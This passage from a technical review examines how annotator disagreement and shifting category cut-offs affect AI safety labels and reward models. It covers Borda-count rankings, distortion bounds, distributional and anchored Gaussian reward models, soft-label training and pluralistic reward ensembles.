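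Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people. Without feedback, the category "blue" widened as blue dots became rarer. When the software told people after each answer whether they were right, the category narrowed. In a pilot, the widening was 0.6 standard deviations and the narrowing 1.2. The narrowing matches an older finding from medical and security screening that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes this as more caution about declaring a target present. Lyu and colleagues found the same two effects with rounded and bumpy shapes, except that people who had just finished the version with feedback did not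 widen the category in the version without it.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews two further limits on the effect. Levari reported in 2022 that it shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme cases, and other researchers found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. On FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, where researchers propose studies for replication, a psychologist wrote in March 2026 that he had reproduced the first study's results from the original data, but that his student had failed to replicate the study with new online participants. His report is informal and gives no details of the design.

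### Safety labels as models improve

As chatbots become safer, annotators see fewer clearly unsafe answers. If they respond as Levari's students did, they will start to flag milder ones. Suppose that of an old model's 1,000 answers, 200 are clearly unsafe and 200 are borderline. Annotators flag all of the clearly unsafe answers and 30% of the borderline ones, for a total of 260. Of a new model's 1,000 answers, only 20 are clearly unsafe and 200 are borderline. With the same cut-off, annotators would flag 80 answers. If they flag 60% of the borderline ones instead, the total is 140, and the measured rate of unsafe answers falls by 46% rather than 69%. A classifier trained on the newer labels would also be stricter about borderline text.

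Annotators might instead narrow the category if supervisors regularly corrected them against reference labels, as people given feedback did in Lyu's experiments. Safety annotators may get occasional feedback, which falls between the two conditions. They also work for longer than a laboratory session and often have a written policy, so we can't predict what they would do from either experiment.

Automated labelling may drift differently from human labelling. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a changing mix of categories and found that it favoured the more common category. When one category made up about 16% of the test items, the network identified only 61% of the items in that category. The Qwen team's classifier likewise became more permissive when the team added safe examples. Both models are small or specialised, so these results may not apply to a large language model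 that labels text by following a policy.

A developer can check for drift by including the same previously labelled items in every batch. If annotators flag more of those items than they used to, their cut-off has moved. Adding enough clearly unsafe items to keep the proportion of unsafe items constant might prevent the drift. Developers can also ask annotators which of two answers is more harmful, since that comparison doesn't depend on where an annotator's cut-off is.

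### Wavering or carelessness

A defender of graded concepts can reply that people should give variable answers near a boundary. In the Rasch model, someone whose cut-off is exactly at an item's position says "unsafe" half the time, even if they understand the concept and pay attention. Their inconsistency shows that the item is borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who prefers one response in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object to treating every inconsistent answer as a weak preference, because some people have no preference, and others react to wording or to the order of the responses.

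Repeated items can help separate wavering from carelessness if they include clear cases as well as borderline ones. The table compares two hypothetical annotators who answer the same question twice. The first follows the Rasch formula with α = 1. The second has a sharp cut-off but guesses at random on 20% of items.

| Item's distance above the cut-off | Wavering annotator changes answer | Careless annotator changes answer |
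|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 18% |
| 4 | 4% | 18% |

A careless annotator and a wavering one could change their answers at the same overall rate, but the wavering annotator's changes are concentrated near the boundary. Students showed this pattern in the two-session experiment of 1978. A developer could therefore repeat 20 clear items to help tell the two apart. The careless annotator would have about a 2% chance of giving the same answer to all 20, compared with 49% for the wavering one. A few changed answers on clear items would not be enough to exclude someone.

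Another way to test whether gradedness explains an annotator's inconsistency is to ask for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a yes-or-no answer. Someone who considers a text about half as harmful as it could be might call it "unsafe" one day and "safe" the next, but should rate it near 50 both times. Gradedness is therefore a good explanation for a changed yes-or-no answer on a borderline text. A rating that swings from 100 to 0 is more likely to come from a misreading, a change of criterion or the lack of any view.

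Other experiments isolate particular causes of inconsistency. If a developer swaps the positions of two responses and the annotator still picks the one on the left, position is influencing the choice. A developer can also test whether phrasing matters by wording the same request in two ways, but only if they also repeat each wording exactly. Without those repeats, they couldn't distinguish an effect of the wording from the annotator's ordinary inconsistency.

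Annotators may remember their first answer if an item comes back too soon, and may really change their minds if it comes back months later. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, studied whether bilingual annotators repeated their own hate-speech labels over time, including when the item came back in another language. A translation may be harder to recognise, but it can also change how offensive a phrase sounds, so the study needed repeats in the same language for comparison.

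Repeating items doesn't reveal some kinds of carelessness. An annotator who clicks "safe" every time is perfectly consistent, and researchers could detect the problem only by including clearly unsafe items. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people who had called every dot blue or every dot not blue in at least one condition. They kept another 12 whose answers depended only weakly on colour, because they could not tell whether these people were careless or unusually strongly affected by rarity. Even in a well-designed experiment, an attentive annotator and one who tosses a coin will both change their answer half the time on an item exactly at the boundary, so researchers can tell them apart only by their answers to other items.

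## Mathematical results on averaging and its alternatives

Hampton's chess example showed that undecided people and firmly divided people can produce the same vote share, and this is also true of preference votes. If 75% of the votes favour answer A over answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this share into a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The three invented populations below all produce that gap. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own scores, so someone who scores A 10 points above B almost always picks A.

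| Population | Votes for A | Fitted score gap | Average of people's own gaps | People who would answer the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours A by 1.1 | 75% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 62.5% |
| 75% favour A by 10, 25% favour B by 10 | 75% | 1.1 | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 80% favour A by 2.7, 20% favour B by 12 | 75% | 1.1 | −0.2 | 91% |

In the third population, B has the higher average score even though A gets three quarters of the votes. A developer who has only one vote from each person can't tell which population the votes came from.

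A second vote from each person would distinguish the two populations. The variance between people in the probability of picking A equals the share who would pick A twice minus the square of the share who pick it on a single vote. That gives 0.5625 − 0.75² = 0 for the first population and 0.75 − 0.75² ≈ 0.19 for the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to correct direct preference optimization for disagreement. Its method trains a model on each person's votes on different pairs, then uses the model to predict how often someone would vote the same way if a pair came up again, so nobody has to see the same pair twice.

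Public data often don't show which votes came from the same person. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses votes from Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The data don't identify voters, so the analysis couldn't separate differences between users from each user's own inconsistency. Even if voters had been identified, there might have been too few votes per user to separate the two. Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

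### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on such mixed votes ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is the average share of votes it would win against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

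The loss function explains the result. When the loss is at its lowest, changing the score of a single response can't reduce it further. For each response a, this requires

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts, and the right side is the actual win rate. Since the left side rises with r(a), a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a solution, which doesn't change the ranking.)

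Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. No three scores can reproduce all the vote shares, so the fitted scores match only the averages. They imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the developer drops C, A beats B by 60% to 40%, so including C changes the winner even though everyone prefers B to C.

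Borda counts can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, which the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among their known failures. Whether B is the wrong choice here is debatable, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. If A deeply offended those people, a developer might reasonably prefer B.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would win.

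In practice, many prompts have only two responses, and a Borda ranking of two responses puts the majority's choice first. The reward model must then generalise from one prompt to another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Dependence on what people compare

Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to direct preference optimization and to data in which some responses appear more often than others. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B gets the higher score whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. A developer could therefore change which response wins by generating more copies of a bad one, even if no annotator changes their mind.

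They looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer option, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs with chatbot responses.

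The reward model's limits can also distort the ranking. Under the assumptions of the Borda theorem, if everyone with a consistent ranking prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this can fail when the reward model is less flexible. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, each favouring responses that lie further in some direction in a space of features. Earlier work had shown that the best-fitting linear reward can score a response above one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width.

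In their polynomial example, two groups of voters disagree about every pair except one, and the two responses in that pair are almost identical. A model of limited flexibility fits the many large disagreements and misranks the one pair on which the groups agree. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover the guarantee under suitable assumptions by using comparisons in which the differences between responses are equally large and point equally in all directions.

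The examples were built to make training fail, so they don't show how often large reward models make such mistakes. The voters are also simpler than people, since a voter who always wants more of a quality can't represent an annotator with an ideal length in mind.

### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each response, which they call distributional preference learning. One version predicts a mean and a spread. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons. A wide range is meant to show that the response's value depends on something the reward model can't see, such as who is judging it. To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate

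r² = variance of mean scores / (variance of mean scores + average variance of each response's scores)

A value near 1 means that the text explains almost all the variation, and a low value means that hidden factors matter a lot.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's preference data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other, and the reward model had no information about which half a comparison came from. With the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, since r² was lowest for the combined data, but r² depends so much on the version that a single value is hard to interpret.

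A second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it picked the annotators' choice on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. All the models were trained on both halves of the data.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
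|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low end" is the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. Scoring responses by the low end penalises those that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used the mean.

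Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward model's choices but didn't train a chatbot on its scores. The hidden factor was also unusually clear-cut, because the annotators had followed two different instructions. The pattern would be much fainter if annotators had read the same instruction and drawn the line in slightly different places.

### Recovering the average

Several of these papers take the average score across people as the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by this average if people's scores vary around it independently and in the same way for every response. (They also require that small deviations in both directions occur.)

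Graded judgement breaks this assumption in two ways. A strict annotator who scores everything a point lower makes the deviations dependent on one another, but this is harmless because the shift cancels when that annotator's scores are compared. More seriously, people vary more in how they judge borderline responses than clear ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, no method can always recover the average ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

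In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people score a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third score them 0, 1 and 4. The rest score the medium one 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries both average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one wins 50.3% of the votes against each of the others. An ordinary reward model would therefore rank the medium summary first, although nobody scores it above 1.

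This happens because the probability of choosing a response cannot exceed 1. Someone who favours a response by 20 points is hardly more likely to choose it than someone who favours it by 10. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that, when scores are linear and differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first response in a comparison, so people with firmer preferences get less weight. Someone whose p is always 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and someone whose p is always 0.99 or 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01.

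Aouad and colleagues propose training the reward model only to agree with as many votes as possible, so that the size of the score gap no longer matters. With enough data, the model's ranking then matches the majority on every pair, if any single ranking can. When people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority and the average favour the same response, which is a reason to follow the majority. In a simulation that did not assume symmetry and used language-model personas based on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the average ranking from 12% to 8%.

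Safety judgements may well be asymmetric. For example, most people might slightly prefer a response that a minority find dangerous, and the majority and the average can then disagree. In the paper's example, 70% favour a response by 1 point and the rest oppose it by 3 or more. The average is against the response, but both the ordinary reward model and the new method would select it.

### The cost of using one vote per person

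Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose. They divide the best achievable average by the average that the method achieves, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. Each person values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the person's value for a response and k sets how consistently people choose. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

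(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

With k = 5, this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The votes split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair. On average, A is worth 0.2 and each other response is worth 0.08, so A is 2.5 times as good, but the votes don't distinguish it from the others.

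Ordinary reward models have a higher worst-case distortion. For large k, it is at least about k and at most the square of the formula above; that square is 6.4 when k = 5. These limits apply when the language model is free to choose any response. If the model has to stay close to its earlier version, as in real pipelines, distortion can grow exponentially with k. When the responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, distortion can be unbounded.

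Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a single score per response, always achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the earlier example with rankings of A, B and C, it would always choose A, even though 40% of people ranked A last. A method with the best worst-case guarantee therefore does not always give the best result in a particular case.

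The bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. They also assume that a value of 1 means the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful given how differently people use rating scales.

### Learning more from each person

In theory, a developer who knows which type of annotator cast each vote can recover the average preference. Suppose there are three equally common types, two that favour A by 2 points and one that favours B by 5. A wins 59% of the votes, but the average gap is −⅓, which favours B. If one person of each type votes, all three pick A about 0.5% of the time and all three pick B about 1.4% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is e^(2+2−5) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, so unanimous votes are more often for B, correctly matching the average.

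Shirali and colleagues build a loss function on this relation. They also prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly must ignore every split vote to find the average reliably. This is surprising for anyone who thinks disagreement should stay in the data, but it doesn't justify the filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference, because Nvidia kept the votes that happened to be closest together rather than one from each type.

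The method works only if people sometimes change their answers. If two types held completely firm and opposite views, they would never vote unanimously, and the developer would learn nothing about the pair being compared. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the researchers redrew votes until all three agreed, and the reward model's agreement with the average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Redrawing would not work with real annotators who remember their answers. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more resources.

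Aiyer and Shao instead ask the same person to repeat a comparison. One answer from each person reveals only the average probability of choosing A. Two answers also reveal how much that probability varies between people, and each further repetition adds detail about its distribution. The number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two options. Each time Δ halves, the developer needs a roughly constant number of extra repetitions per person, and also more people. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

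Another method draws the number of repetitions at random for each person. Some people answer many times, but in one set of simulations the average ranged from only 1 to 2.24 repetitions per person.

These results also require a person's repeated answers to be independent. If people repeat their earlier answers from memory, someone with no real preference will look certain, and the method will give their vote too much weight. The proofs also assume that everyone has the same known level of consistency, so they don't allow for some annotators being more careless than others.

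### Whether certainty measures strength

Most of the results about averages assume that people choose more consistently when they care more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters, and reports that the Bradley-Terry model poorly predicts the preference strengths that annotators state directly. Graded concepts illustrate the problem. In Hampton's piano example, everyone is sure which of the top two notes is higher, although the notes differ very little. Annotators could likewise be certain that one answer is slightly more harmful than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their agreement would imply a large difference.

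*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even a perfectly measured vote share has many explanations. It writes the log odds of a choice as

log odds = attention × score gap + default

The default is a lean that doesn't depend on the responses' value, such as a habit of picking the first one. A 75% share has log odds of 1.1, which could come from any of these combinations:

| Attention | Score gap in favour of A | Default in favour of A |
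|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.1 |

In the last row, the annotators think B is better, but a default habit leads most of them to choose A. More votes of the same kind, or a larger reward model, can't show which row is true. If there are no defaults, the votes show which response is better but still not by how much. Swapping the positions of the responses would measure one kind of default, but measuring attention requires other data, such as results from an experiment that varies attention.

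### Two thresholds for a mean and a spread

The mean-and-spread version of distributional preference learning is also known as a Gaussian reward model. It assumes that people's scores for a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

If A and B have means of 2 and 1 and both have a spread of 1, about 76% of people should prefer A. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons can't determine these means and spreads. The 76% stays the same if we add the same amount to both means, as with Bradley-Terry scores, or if we double both means and both spreads.

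This matters less if a developer only wants to rank the responses to one prompt, because applying the same changes to all of them doesn't affect their ranking. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the multiplier could mathematically differ for every prompt. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether people disagree more about one prompt's answers than about another's.

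Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two absolute questions about each response, which they call anchors. Each asks whether the response's score reaches a fixed threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of people who say yes at the lower threshold t₁ and the higher threshold t₂. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁

With thresholds at 0 and 1, the formulas give:

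| Pass the threshold at 0 | Pass the threshold at 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 69% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree about the second one more.

The anchors are category cut-offs, so they bring back the differences in strictness that comparisons remove. But the proof assumes that the thresholds are fixed. Suppose the true mean and spread are both 1, but people's cut-offs vary around 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, independently of their scores. The pass rates become 76% and 50%, and the formula gives a spread of 1.41. The model would overestimate disagreement about the response because it counts differences in strictness as differences in score.

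Disagreement between two groups also violates the assumption of a normal distribution. If half of all people score a response 3 and the other half score it −1, then half pass it at each threshold, so z₁ and z₂ are both 0 and the formula divides by zero. A mean and a spread can't describe such a split, but several reward models could represent each group separately.

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known means and spreads, and the anchored model recovered both. They then trained reward models on four real datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, a public test, the anchored versions trained on MultiPref scored 78% to 82%, compared with 73% for the Gaussian model without anchors and 72% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, the anchored versions scored 80% to 84%, and both other models scored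 79%. But on PPE-P, a second test, the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref did best, at 59.3%.

These results don't show that the spread measures human disagreement, because the anchor labels came from AI models. An existing reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored each response, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. A response therefore passed the upper threshold if it scored in the top quarter of the training data, whether or not anyone would call it good. Each response also had only one pass-or-fail label per threshold, so the labels didn't directly record disagreement between people. The anchored models may have improved partly because they learned from another model's scores, which the comparison models never received.

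A direct test would need several people to judge each response against the same two written standards. If they also judged a shared set of reference responses, researchers could estimate each person's cut-offs, as Kennedy and colleagues did for hate speech, and remove differences in strictness before calculating the spread.

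## Training experiments that keep disagreement in the data

Developers who want to preserve disagreement can store only the share of votes each label received on an item, or they can also record who cast each vote and train a model to predict each annotator's labels. To compare these methods, researchers need a test other than the usual one, which counts how often a model matches the majority label.

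### Scoring a model on split votes

Suppose 60% of a large population would call a text unsafe. One classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99. Both match the majority label, so accuracy can't tell them apart. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls for evaluation that goes beyond accuracy and lists scores that compare a model's probabilities with the vote shares. One of them is the KL divergence:

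KL = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k, and q_k is the model's probability for that label. With natural logarithms, the first classifier scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 1.18.

In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) propose a score that is easier to interpret, called "soft accuracy". It adds up the smaller of p_k and q_k for each label, which gives 1 for the first classifier and 0.61 for the second. They adapted it from the analysis of satellite images, where one patch can be part land and part water. They describe vote shares as degrees of membership in a fuzzy set, but the calculation is the same whatever the shares mean. Hampton's warning that a 60% vote doesn't make a text 60% unsafe still applies.

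Scores are also less accurate when each item has few votes. If 60% of a population would give a text a certain label, the share among five annotators will typically miss that figure by about 22 percentage points, and even a perfect model will appear to be wrong by that much. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove that with squared error, this sampling error adds the same expected amount to every model's score. Researchers can still compare models on the same data, but the scores overstate how far each model is from the population.

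A model can get a perfect score on all of these measures without any information about why annotators disagree. To test whether it has learned who disagrees, researchers need its predictions for individual annotators.

### Training on vote shares

Soft-label training needs several votes per item but no record of who cast them. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues trained small classifiers once on majority labels and once on soft labels. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and what a photograph shows.

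| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy: majority / soft labels | KL divergence: majority / soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |

Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on average, but their results table gives 32% only for the photographs, and the average of the three reductions is 20%. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the soft-label classifiers were trained on the quantity that the test measures. Accuracy, a more independent check, improved on one of the three tasks.

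The classifiers also remained poor at predicting which items people would disagree on. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 with majority labels to 0.28 with soft labels.

Developers can get the same effect without putting fractions into the loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, drew one vote at random for each photograph before every pass through the data. They prove that the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. Measured against the full set of votes, the loss was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with random votes. When they shuffled the votes between photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding noise.

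When votes were scarce, training on individual votes worked slightly better than training on soft labels. With five votes per photograph, the loss was 0.565 when the classifier cycled through the votes one at a time and 0.586 with soft labels. Individual votes did better across settings, but each setting had only five training runs. Reusing the same vote for many passes was much worse than drawing a new one each time. The loss was 0.503 with a new vote on every pass and 0.669 when each drawn vote was kept for 50 passes. This is a concern for preference datasets with one vote per comparison, although developers usually make far fewer passes through them.

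More elaborate training methods have not clearly improved on using soft labels or annotators' separate votes. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 methods on six datasets and found that these two did best in most cases. The benefit of soft labels depends on how ambiguous the items are. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy over majority labels on ambiguous images, and much less on ordinary handwritten digits.

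Soft labels record only how annotators' answers were distributed, so the classifier receives the same target whatever caused the disagreement. The photograph experiments also differ greatly from safety labelling, because an animal in a blurry picture belongs to a particular species whatever people call it.

### Fuzzy preferences in FGD-Align

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from fuzzy logic to preference labels. The method turns several people's ratings of two responses into one training target:

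1. It converts each rating into three numbers: a low, a middle and a high estimate of how far the person prefers response A. "Slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), "clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6).
2. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, it estimates a consensus, orders the annotators by their distance from it and takes a weighted average.
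3. It combines the criteria, giving more weight to those on which annotators agree.
4. It averages the final three numbers to get a single strength μ, and trains the language model on "A is better" with weight μ and "B is better" with weight 1 − μ.

The last step applies soft-label training to direct preference optimization. Here "fuzzy" refers to strength of preference and consensus, and the target μ doesn't measure how far a response belongs to a category such as "harmful". Unlike a vote share, μ reflects how strongly people prefer a response, so four people who slightly prefer A produce a weaker target than four who clearly prefer it. But μ combines strength and consensus in one number. With equal weights, four "slightly better" ratings for A average 0.7, and so do three "clearly better" ratings for A and one for B.

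The three-number estimates add nothing under the published formulas. Every triple is symmetrical and has the same width, so averaging its numbers returns the middle one. Pan and colleagues nevertheless report that accuracy on MultiPref fell from 90% to 85.5% when they replaced the triples with single numbers. That is a difference of nine pairs in a test of 200, and it may come from chance variation in training.

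The weighting also sits oddly with the aim of preserving minority views. With four annotators, as in MultiPref, the published settings give the person furthest from the consensus about 7% of the weight. (The person closest to it also gets 7%, and the other two get about 42% each.)

FGD-Align improved on ordinary training with majority labels. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, it chose the majority's response 90% of the time, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training. It was also better at distinguishing disputed pairs from undisputed ones. When one pair of each kind is picked at random, it gives the disputed pair the probability closer to 50% in 81% of cases, compared with 75% for ordinary training.

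A third score, for disputed pairs alone, is less useful because it treats 50% as the ideal answer for every pair. A model that always answered 50% would score a perfect 1, while one that correctly predicted a 75–25 split would score lower. The language model scored 0.920 before any preference training and 0.921 after FGD-Align. FGD-Align records the spread and strength of preferences, but it can't distinguish differences in annotators' cut-offs from differences in their criteria.

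### From ratings to a chatbot's behaviour

Most of these experiments test a classifier or a choice between two given responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, examined the text that models wrote after training. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

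The researchers then trained seven language models, mostly with direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their output. The table shows how each way of handling disagreement affected toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating per response | −0.146 |
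| Only responses with identical ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. However, averaging did almost as well, even though it replaces each response's ratings with one number that doesn't record disagreement. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from keeping the degree of toxicity. If three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, the average is about 3.3, which rounds to 3, but no rating has a majority.

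The amount of data also varied. Only about 260 responses had identical ratings, which could explain why that version did worst.

Finer rating scales helped too. Training on the original five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels and 0.198 when they used two levels. The two-level version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data.

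The choice of annotators mattered less than the choice of method. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These results don't show whether the groups used different cut-offs or different criteria.

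The optimization method had a larger effect. When Ali and colleagues trained for both qualities together, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, versus 0.020 for group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same prompt and rewards the better ones.

Lower toxicity is a reasonable goal, but a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a chatbot reflects its annotators' disagreement. A model that reproduced the full range of views about acceptable jokes might well score worse on toxicity. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using graded ratings than for preserving disagreement.

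### Several reward functions in place of one

A single set of scores can't reproduce some patterns of votes, such as the earlier example in which 60% of people ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, can match those votes exactly if they are weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

Halpern and colleagues build on this idea. Each reward function in their ensemble casts a vote for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble's prediction is the total weight of the functions that favour A:

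p̂(A preferred to B) = Σ α_j × [1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0]

Here r_j is reward function j, α_j is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this prediction matches the share of annotators who prefer A. In the lock example, where four out of five people preferred answer A, functions with a total weight of 0.8 should give A the higher reward. The method needs several votes per pair but no record of who cast them.

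An ensemble with one reward function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be huge, and nobody can observe those functions directly. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares. They also prove that a small ensemble can be close to calibrated. If ε is the acceptable average squared error, the number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators.

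To see why, suppose we draw k annotators at random and use their rankings as the ensemble. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers A, the ensemble's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one group of k annotators must do as well as this average. So 25 functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points.

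Another theorem limits how much weight an ensemble must give to extreme reward functions, which disagree with people far more often than the best function does. This guarantee is weak when annotators often disagree with each other. In MultiPref, the majority choice gets 63% of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with 37% of them. No function can disagree three times as often, because that would be 111% of the votes. If a smaller multiple counts as extreme, the theorem still allows extreme functions to have more than half of the weight.

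For real data, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in steps:

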